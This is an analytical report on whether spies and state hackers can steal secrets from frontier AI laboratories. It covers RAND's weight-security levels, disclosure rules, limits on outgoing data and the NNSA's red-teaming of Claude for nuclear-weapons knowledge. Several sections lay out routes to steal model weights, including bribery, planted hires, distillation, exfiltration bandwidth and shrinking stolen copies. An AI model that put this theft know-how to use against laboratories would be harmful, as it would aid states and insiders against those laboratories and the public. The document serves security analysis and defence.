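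The security company CrowdStrike found that Chinese state-linked actors carried out 58% of the intrusions against technology firms that it detected and attributed to a state. The main limitation of this figure is that it counts hacking, so it is not evidence of whether any laboratory employs a spy. It also doesn't measure how many intrusions occurred, and it covers a sector that includes thousands of companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

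### Reasons to believe it

The laboratories are extremely valuable targets. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking abilities. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. But his ministry runs China's foreign spying, and it would be strange if he worried about these models in print and did not try to learn more about them.

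The labs' defences also seem beatable. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports that security assessments placed both companies below the third of RAND's five levels. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, so the company evidently takes the danger seriously. But the hiring may be a precaution, and it does not show that Anthropic found any spies.

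States have had spies in projects that were better guarded than frontier AI laboratories. At least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, even though the army fenced it off and read the staff's mail. Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass confessed in 1950. The public learned about Theodore Hall only in the mid-1990s, and about Oscar Seborer in 2019. In 1949, nobody had publicly exposed a spy at Los Alamos, but that did not mean there had been none.

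Los Alamos had several thousand workers, so four spies is very roughly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly have several. But Los Alamos is famous for its spies, and a project that nobody penetrated would not come to mind as an example. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time, and some of its admirers volunteered to spy. China probably has fewer such admirers in San Francisco, though it can offer money or a prestigious job, or put pressure on relatives.

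### Reasons for doubt

Chinese companies' behaviour is some evidence against Gladstone's claim of routine theft. They used thousands of fake accounts to distil Claude, which they would have had much less reason to do if they already had its weights. It therefore seems unlikely that China's leading developers can easily obtain whole stolen models, but this does not rule out a spy who takes training methods, or an intelligence service that keeps what it steals to itself.

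Rivals can also learn a laboratory's methods without a spy. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. A rival can openly hire an engineer at a higher salary and learn a lot from what the engineer remembers. A state that gets enough from these sources may decide that a spy is not worth the risk of a scandal, although intelligence services tend to keep collecting even when they have enough.

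Neither of the known insider cases has established that a foreign intelligence service had someone inside a frontier laboratory. A court found that Ding stole Google's secrets but acquitted him of economic espionage, and prosecutors have not alleged that a government directed Alfozan. The cases do show that insiders can commit extensive misconduct for a while before they are caught.

### How earlier claims turned out

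The US Justice Department tested many suspicions of Chinese spying through its China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022. In 2021, MIT Technology Review found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted.

That conviction rate is hard to interpret because many defendants were hackers or businesspeople abroad whom the US could not arrest. The cases against academics are more informative. Prosecutors often accused them of hiding Chinese jobs or funding on official forms rather than of spying, and many of the charges failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022.

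The programme also included at least one classic spying case. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, invited an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk in China and then tried to get technical information about the company's jet engines. The engineer cooperated with the FBI, which arranged for Xu's arrest in Belgium in 2018. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and he received a 20-year sentence. The danger was real, but even with subpoenas and named suspects, investigators accused many people they could not convict, so an estimate that names nobody deserves less confidence than their accusations did.

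In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny spy chips on circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. The chips had allegedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine cited 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further story in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

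Like the claims about AI laboratories, the story involved a valuable target, a feasible method and many anonymous sources. Its seventeen sources may be weaker support than the number suggests, because several of them may have heard the same thing from the same person. Readers cannot tell whether that happened, either with these sources or with Gladstone's insiders.

A closer comparison is Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. In 2022 he told the US Senate that, about a week before Twitter fired him, he learned the company had received a warning that at least one agent of China's Ministry of State Security was on its payroll. No public charge is known to have followed. But he ran security and described a specific warning that senators could ask the FBI about. Coxon's estimate would be much more persuasive if he could point to something similar.

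### The cost to foreign-born staff

Six days after the FBI arrested Alfozan, Sexton's *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (2026) generalized from one accused engineer to foreign workers. The article's summary also called Alfozan a spy, which goes beyond the charge against him.

The arithmetic that makes Coxon's estimate plausible also makes broad suspicion unfair. Suppose 10,000 employees include two or three spies, and a screening programme far more accurate than real ones catches every spy and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent people, who would make up around 98% of those under suspicion.

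Nationality is a poor guide to who is a spy. Three of the four known spies at Los Alamos were born in the United States, and Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee accused of working for Saudi Arabia, was an American citizen. A citizenship rule would stop some possible spies, but it would also exclude a large part of the workforce. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the US.

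Some employees of Chinese descent would leave rather than work under suspicion. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted after the China Initiative, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Respondents chose to take part, so worried scientists may be overrepresented. Still, an engineer who moves to a Chinese company legally takes years of knowledge along, so a campaign against spies could give China more of that knowledge than the spies did.

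Suspicion may also make real spying harder to catch. If the security services in China visit an employee's parents, the employee needs to be able to tell the company without losing a job or a visa. But the employee is safest keeping quiet if the company treats every Chinese-born engineer as a likely agent.

### Who gains by speaking or staying silent

Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, reports that Coxon says he left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he does not profit if his warnings raise the company's value. Goertzel argues that Coxon was a longtime believer in AI catastrophe whose resignation was part of an organised media campaign. Neither point is evidence of whether there are spies at Anthropic, and both matter only because people have little besides Coxon's judgement to rely on.

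A former colleague, Will DePue, called Coxon a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). A normal researcher with real evidence of a spy has good reasons not to announce it on a podcast. Announcing it would warn the suspect, could break a confidentiality agreement, and might lead to a libel suit. US trade-secret law protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government or a lawyer, so a private report is much safer. People who make public claims about spies will therefore tend to have weaker evidence.

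Security vendors gain customers when companies worry about spies, and Gladstone's business is advising the government on the dangers it describes. Vendors may also know more than anyone else, because they see inside many companies. But their clients expect confidentiality, so vendors usually publish a percentage for a whole industry or a story with the names removed.

An arrest gives officials good publicity and supports their requests for money and tighter export controls. Before an arrest, they usually gain more by staying silent. An FBI team that has found a spy may want to watch for months to learn who the handler is and what else the spy has taken. Even after that, a trial could expose a secret source.

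The companies are more willing to talk about attacks from outside than about spies among their staff. Anthropic said it published its report on misuse because it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". That is a reasonable motive, but reports of Chinese distillation also support the case for the chip restrictions that Anthropic favours. Disclosing that an employee was a spy would be much more embarrassing, since the company hired the person. It could also scare customers and investors, and lead the government to decide whom the laboratory may employ. The FBI may also ask a company to say nothing while it investigates.

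A company would tell the public the same thing whether it had no spies, had not noticed its spy, or was quietly helping the FBI.

### What companies must disclose

An AI company that discovers a spy may not have to disclose it promptly, or at all. The SEC's four-day rule did not cover OpenAI when a hacker got into its messaging systems in 2023, but it has applied to Anthropic since the company's shares began trading. The rule covers serious incidents on or through a company's information systems. An employee who secretly downloads training methods could trigger it, but one who memorises them, or plants a microphone in a meeting room, might not. The attorney general can also delay disclosure by finding that it would endanger national security or public safety, and such a finding is quite likely in a spying case.

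California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to report under that part of the law that a foreign service had copied its model. The European Union's stricter AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the accompanying code of practice gives them five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of weights. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office, which does not have to publish them.

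The most direct reporting duty falls on companies cleared to handle classified US government work, which must report actual, probable or possible espionage at any of their sites to the FBI. In 2023, OpenAI decided privately that an intruder had no connection to a foreign state. A cleared laboratory would have had much less room to do that under this rule. The rule does not require companies to tell the public.

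## How well the laboratories are defended

Outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratories employ spies, but they can roughly judge whether the laboratories' defences would stop one. Most such assessments use the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which matches five levels of security to five classes of attacker. On that scale, OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep out most criminals but cannot reliably keep out a capable state. The evidence for their exact ratings is thin, but the general conclusion has better support because Anthropic has admitted that it applies to its own defences.

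### Attacks and attackers

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal model weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment or breaking into a data centre. The most extreme is a military takeover. RAND found real examples of the vast majority of these attacks, mostly against organisations other than AI laboratories.

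A company has to think about all of these at once, because excellent network security does nothing about a bribed engineer. It can choose which attackers it wants to stop, though, and RAND sorts them by what they can put into a single operation:

| Class | People, time and budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers |
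| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with good access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

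Each security level should stop attackers of the same-numbered class, so level 4 should stop class 4. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run class 4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a laboratory could face one even if it isn't a top priority for any state.

### How RAND set the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. It asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack, then sorted the answers into five bands. A few rows show how much the attacker matters:

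| Attack | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribery | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
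| Distillation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These estimates are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so they are not the odds that China will steal Claude.

RAND then put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of carrying out the attack it guards against. By this rule, defences against planted job applicants start at level 4, although Anthropic says people with false identities have already applied. RAND adjusted the results over several rounds of discussion with the experts.

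The levels therefore rest on expert judgement rather than on test attacks against laboratories. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND describes its scores as a "center of mass" of their opinions rather than a true average. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about the top of the scale, where some thought level 3 measures would stop everyone and others thought nothing could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operation.

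If the scores are wrong, they probably understate what states can do. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

Some of the scores are also out of date. In 2024 the experts gave an ordinary state operation a 20–40% chance of success with distillation, which RAND marked as an attack that could change very quickly. Anthropic now accuses seven Chinese developers of using it. AI may be changing the attacker classes too. In September 2026 someone in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). If one person with an AI agent can do what used to take ten professionals, a company with level 3 defences will face many more attackers of that strength than RAND expected.

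### What each level requires

At level 1, a company does what any sensible company would do. It updates its software, logs access to sensitive files and requires more than a password to log in. At level 2, it also keeps its model weights on servers, not laptops, guards its data centres and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. RAND warns that level 2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest remaining risks.

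Level 3 is the first that deals with insiders. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people make full copies. The company checks every employee's background and rescreens those with sensitive access every six months. It also has an elite outside team attack it using employee logins. RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. For Anthropic, which has roughly 5,300 employees, 5% is about 265 people.

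At level 4 the company assumes that attackers know many software flaws that nobody else has found. It therefore builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. The weights sit in separate rooms or data centres, where nobody may bring a phone. Chips decrypt the weights only inside a protected area that runs approved code, a technique called confidential computing. The company also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' honesty. It needs four independent layers of defence, up from two at level 3, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail.

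Level 5 requires eight such layers. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when they are being used to serve customers, and everyone who goes near them has an escort. In 2024 RAND thought that no company could yet reach this level and that the missing technology might take about five years to develop. RAND defines a level 5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

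The scale covers only the theft of weights, not other dangers such as sabotage by a rival state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a parallel set of levels for training methods and added six kinds of attack, including surveillance and looking over someone's shoulder. Their main remedy is to divide up information so that few people know a whole method. A laboratory could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2, so a single rating for the whole company can be misleading.

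### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Weights are easier to protect than methods partly because the files are so big. Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit (0.125 gigabytes) per second, a thief could copy them in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If hardware limits outgoing data to one gigabyte per day, the same theft would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. By then the model would be badly out of date, and the company would have had years to notice the theft.

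For level 4, RAND suggests an even stricter limit on total output, about 5% of the weights' size per year. That is 100 gigabytes for this model, so copying all the weights would take 20 years.

The thief may not need a full copy, however. Models still work fairly well if each weight is rounded to four bits. If the company stores 16 bits per weight, a rounded copy is 500 gigabytes and takes 500 days to steal at one gigabyte a day. Many models also use different parts to process different tokens, and RAND thinks that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. A rounded copy of that quarter would take 125 days. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size.

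A tight limit is also hard to combine with selling the model. Text takes up about four bytes per token, so a daily limit of one gigabyte allows about 250 million tokens. Anthropic says that Alibaba's traffic alone peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, that traffic would have been about 24 times the limit. The limit therefore suits machines that store weights or run research, but not those that answer the public, which also hold copies of the weights. For the public-facing machines, a company can use simple, specialised hardware that can only pass on requests and answers.

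RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on data leaving the systems that hold model weights. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, but it did not publish a figure.

Such a limit would not stop a thief who carries a storage device out of the building, or an administrator who can switch the limit off. It would also fail if a second copy of the weights were kept on an unprotected machine. It would do little to protect training methods. At 200 kilobytes a page, the 14,000 pages that Ding took from Google would come to 2.8 gigabytes, or three days' allowance, and Ding used a laptop that the limit would not have covered. The limit would not prevent distillation either, because a distiller needs only the answers that the company sells.

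### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two unnamed people put both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026).

Accounts of this differ. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also has "at or just below". The text of Mehta's article has "at or below", but its summary puts both companies "below the required" level 3. RAND does not require any level, and "below" is a stronger claim than the sources made. Whether the companies are at level 3 or below it matters most for criminals and insiders, whom a company at level 3 should usually stop. It matters less for a state,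 since level 3 is too low to stop one.

It is also unclear who made the assessment. RAND wrote the scale, but anyone can apply it. Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. If so, the reviewers could have learned a lot from former employees and published policies but could not have checked how many people can copy the weights, which is central to level 3. The rating rests on anonymous descriptions of unpublished reviews, and Reuters could not verify the report.

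Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". This is her personal estimate, and others have made similar ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) that most laboratories were between levels 2 and 3.

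These estimates agree fairly well, but they come from a small community of people who read the same reports, and none is an audit. Taken at face value, they suggest that the companies have moved up by less than one level in nearly three years. That would be slow, given that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, according to Ladish.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, since the company can see its own systems and has little reason to invent a weakness in them. According to Faisal, Anthropic called its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who combine several unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

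The admission also fits a rating of "just below" level 3, because level 3 should stop insiders as well as criminals. How well it fits depends on what Anthropic means by "sophisticated". RAND's class 3 includes a senior researcher acting alone, but an employee equipped and trained by an intelligence service would belong in a higher class.

Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the standard. This is probably true, but Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence here because the company cannot inspect its rivals' systems and looks better if they share the problem.

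### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that tie security to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required a "High" standard of security for models that crossed its High threshold for dangerous capabilities. It listed types of control, such as access management, supply-chain security and audits, but did not translate the standard into RAND's levels. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for models that crossed the next threshold, Critical, and promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

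In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly level 2 for a model that could greatly help with serious cyberattacks, level 3 for one that substantially speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate a research team's work. These recommendations do not show what level Google has reached, and the Financial Times's ratings did not cover Google. By Google's standard, OpenAI and Anthropic are about one level short of what they would need for a model that automates AI research.

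### The claim about broken encryption

Mehta also claims American officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had each built software that can break some of the encryption protecting financial systems and national security information.

The claim probably comes from a warning the NSA issued on 2 December. According to Faisal, the agency said that recent undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also issued a joint statement urging organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

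That statement is official, but it supports less than Mehta's version. A discovery must still be turned into software before it can break anything, and in Faisal's account the warning does not identify the companies that made the discoveries. The joint statement does not identify them either, since Apple, Oracle and Cloudflare also signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic are still obvious candidates. The danger may also be fairly close. The site that carried Faisal's article reported that Google's Chrome will stop trusting certificates based on P-256, a very common standard, on 15 March 2027. Companies rarely replace something so widespread in three months without a pressing reason.

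If a laboratory does hold such a discovery, its security rating for weights is a poor guide to the discovery's safety. A new way to attack encryption might fit in a few pages, so a spy could steal it as easily as a training method. A state that had stored years of intercepted messages could then start reading them. The laboratory's own weights could also be at risk, because it uses encryption to protect them.

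### People and buildings

The companies' most visible defences deal with staff and visitors. According to Constantin's summary, the Financial Times described these defences in November, relying on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. The company also has turnstiles, "tented spaces", and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms.

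Meta's Superintelligence Lab has its own building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic says that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risks. Its national-security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

Some of these measures match RAND's recommendations. A closed building compartmentalizes information, which is the main protection for training methods. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people, and RAND recommends that a level 4 security team have experience with intelligence agencies. Board members and advisers can help a laboratory reach officials in Washington, but they do not do security work such as checking access logs.

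Monitoring of staff can also work better if colleagues take part. In almost 40% of the cases in a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND cites this finding as a reason to make reporting easy. At Google, by contrast, a colleague scanned Ding's badge for him while he was in China.

None of this shows much about how well the weights are protected, since they are usually stored in a data centre far from the turnstiles. It would be more useful to know how many people can copy the weights and whether a skilled outside team has recently tried and failed to steal them. A company could publish both answers without helping an attacker much, but the accounts of these defences include neither.

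### Isolation and research speed

Rosen thinks better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. All of these measures would slow research, because engineers would wait for approvals, lose convenient software and learn less from colleagues on other projects.

Safety research would suffer too. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, which even level 3 allows only on an isolated network.

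But a laboratory gains little from moving fast if a rival can steal the result. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a foreign competitor, and isolation slows its research by 10%, or about 1.2 months a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, isolation is worth the delay when it cuts the yearly chance of a theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why isolation is clearly worthwhile if a state would otherwise almost certainly steal the work, and hard to justify if theft is unlikely or isolation would not prevent it.

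The calculation understates the benefit of isolation because it leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else. The company would bear only a small part of that harm, so the public should want more security than the company would choose. But the calculation also understates how far isolation could set the company back. Its other competitors are American, and if they keep working at full speed, the company loses ground to them whether or not a theft happens.

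Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons". He guessed that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and expected competition to push companies towards level 3 or perhaps 4.

Companies do not have to isolate everything. The full title of *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests starting with internal models. This makes sense because they are often the most valuable models to steal, and a company can limit outgoing data from a model it is not yet selling without turning customers away. The drawback is that the company's own researchers will want to use these models constantly.

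Finished models may be easier to isolate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a level 5 data centre built only to run trained models, with strict divisions between its parts and one-way data links. Operators would have to accept limited connections and software that they could not readily change. Those limits might be acceptable for a model that answers questions for a government department, but they would hinder researchers, who change their software every day, and restrict agents that need to browse the web.

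### Government help and binding rules

Rosen wants the US government to give the companies specialist help and classified assessments of the threats they face. RAND also expects level 5 to need support from the national security community. A government can look up a job applicant in its intelligence files, while a company can do little more than check references and public records. A government can also warn a laboratory that a foreign service is targeting a particular employee.

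Government-standard vetting has a high price, though. An American security clearance normally requires citizenship, which would shut out much of the laboratories' workforce.

Hackers also steal from governments. Ladish cites the F-35 fighter, whose designs Chinese hackers stole partly by attacking less secure contractors. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts and foreign contacts. Spies could use a similar database on AI researchers to choose whom to blackmail.

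The best argument for binding rules is that voluntary help would not solve the competition problem. If every laboratory has to pay for the same protection, none loses ground to the others by paying. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the dangers the laboratories describe and what they spend on security, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute argues that the laboratories work on technology key to defence without the security and oversight that people expect of a defence contractor.

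Existing law is much looser. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and criminals. Neither sets a minimum level of protection against states.

A separate RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that an effective system needs four things: a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. The American system for nuclear plants has all four. The regulator defines the attackers a plant must be able to repel, and stages a mock attack on each plant at least every three years. Such systems can be fragile. In July 2023 Congress let the legal authority for the chemical industry's main anti-terrorism security programme expire, so inspectors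 could no longer enforce the rules.

Writing RAND's five levels directly into law would be a mistake. RAND did not intend them as a standard, and its experts disagreed most about levels 4 and 5, the ones that matter against states. A checklist from 2024 would also miss new kinds of attack.

A regulator could instead test whether the defences work, as the nuclear industry's regulator does. It could give a skilled team employee logins and several months to try to copy a dummy file the size of a real model. Even the best team would have far fewer people and less money than a top-priority state operation, so passing the test would not prove that a laboratory was safe from China. But a failure would be hard to dispute, and Anthropic could no longer object that its assessors had never seen inside the company.

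## Testing models for nuclear-weapons knowledge

Outsiders have had better access to at least one laboratory's models than to its security systems. In April 2024, specialists from the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, began testing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear-weapons knowledge. The results are secret. Most of the public evidence is narrower. It comes from Anthropic and concerns a classifier that the company built with the NNSA to flag suspicious conversations.

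### Why a company cannot mark the answers

A laboratory that wants to test a model for biological-weapons knowledge can hire virologists to question it and publish the scores they give it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports such scores, so readers can see them even if they think the tests are poor. Biologists rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's), and the median rating was 2. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.

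The people qualified to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons mostly learned the subject in classified government work, and they could go to prison for sharing what they know. Even a score can reveal classified information. If a model gives five different answers to a question about weapon design and the evaluator reports that the third is right, the company learns a secret. Evaluators therefore have to report results in general terms. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) shared only high-level metrics and guidance, and that Anthropic did not publish the results.

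The model's answers are also a problem, because a correct one may be Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it. The company would then have a nuclear secret on its servers and might have no way of knowing.

Uplift is harder to test than knowledge, because a model may produce a lot of physics without making anyone better at building a weapon. The obvious method is to give two groups the same task, let only one use the model, and compare the results. The Livermore weapons laboratory ran something like the half without a model in the 1960s, when it asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that experts considered credible. The physicists needed security clearances, since anything they worked out would be secret. Volunteers in a modern trial would need clearances for the same reason, so a company could not run one without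 the government.

Few people understand both AI and nuclear weapons well enough to design such tests. After spending a week with AI developers in the San Francisco area, Murphy wrote in *Two Black Boxes* that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to learn more about each other's work.

### Secret from the moment of creation

Under the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Most other American secrets begin as ordinary information that an official then decides to classify. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

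In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson apply the doctrine to AI models. If a model explains how to build a bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the explanation entirely from public web pages. The weights might also be born secret if anyone can download them and retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If the company keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret. The Act lets the attorney general seek a court order against someone who is "about to" break it, so the government could try to stop the release of a downloadable model, which nobody can take back.

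The nearest precedent is a 1979 case in which the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, over an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources, but the government argued that the danger came from putting certain concepts together for the first time. A judge temporarily blocked publication. The precedent is weak because the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the legal doctrine behind the suit is constitutional. If courts accepted the argument about combining public facts, it would apply readily to language models, since much of what they do is combine scattered material.

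Free speech is the main constitutional difficulty. Mark and Scher (2025), two AI policy researchers, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also think classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone hears it. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. In their view, even restricting the release of an open model would be a prior restraint.

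It is also unclear what a company has to know to violate the Act. The Act punishes people who share Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own warnings could count against it, citing Anthropic's statement in October 2024 that serious nuclear and other weapons risks from AI were getting substantially closer. If a court agreed, a company would be safer never testing its models for nuclear knowledge. But a company that had asked the NNSA to test them would have a good defense against the charge that it meant harm.

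The doctrine also has an exception that could matter for AI agents doing research. The Department of Energy has let scientists work openly on certain new methods of separating isotopes until one shows reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of weapons material. Officials would find it hard to tell when an agent running thousands of calculations overnight had reached that point.

SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harm from weapons that their models helped to create. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Atomic Energy Act may already give the federal government exclusive authority over the nuclear part of such a law.

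### What the NNSA did

The NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its specialists red-teamed the models, trying to get them to do what they should not, in a top-secret cloud environment that Amazon runs for the government. WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports that the Department of Energy already had access to the servers for this environment. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment before.

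Moving the model to the testers avoids much of the secrecy problem. The specialists can type in classified questions, and any secrets in the answers stay on machines approved to hold them. However, Anthropic sees only what the NNSA chooses to pass on.

After about a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company's staff. Anthropic has since described the list as controlled but not classified. Its engineers used the list to build the classifier, which the company announced on 21 August 2025. Anthropic also offered the approach to other laboratories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

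Because the list leaves out classified details, the classifier probably works by recognising what a user seems to be trying to do. It would have no obvious way to tell accurate classified information from a confidently stated error. That is acceptable for finding people with bad intentions, but it means the classifier does not measure how much Claude knows.

### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, which it generated from NNSA examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic used artificial prompts to protect users' privacy. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%.

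We can calculate from those three figures that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. All the errors were misses, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong are the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful ones it missed. If there were 300 prompts in total, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

Eighty harmless conversations is a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no errors on 80 of them. Anthropic also refined the classifier over several rounds of feedback, and does not specify in its account whether the prompts behind the final figures had already been used for tuning. If they had, the figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy.

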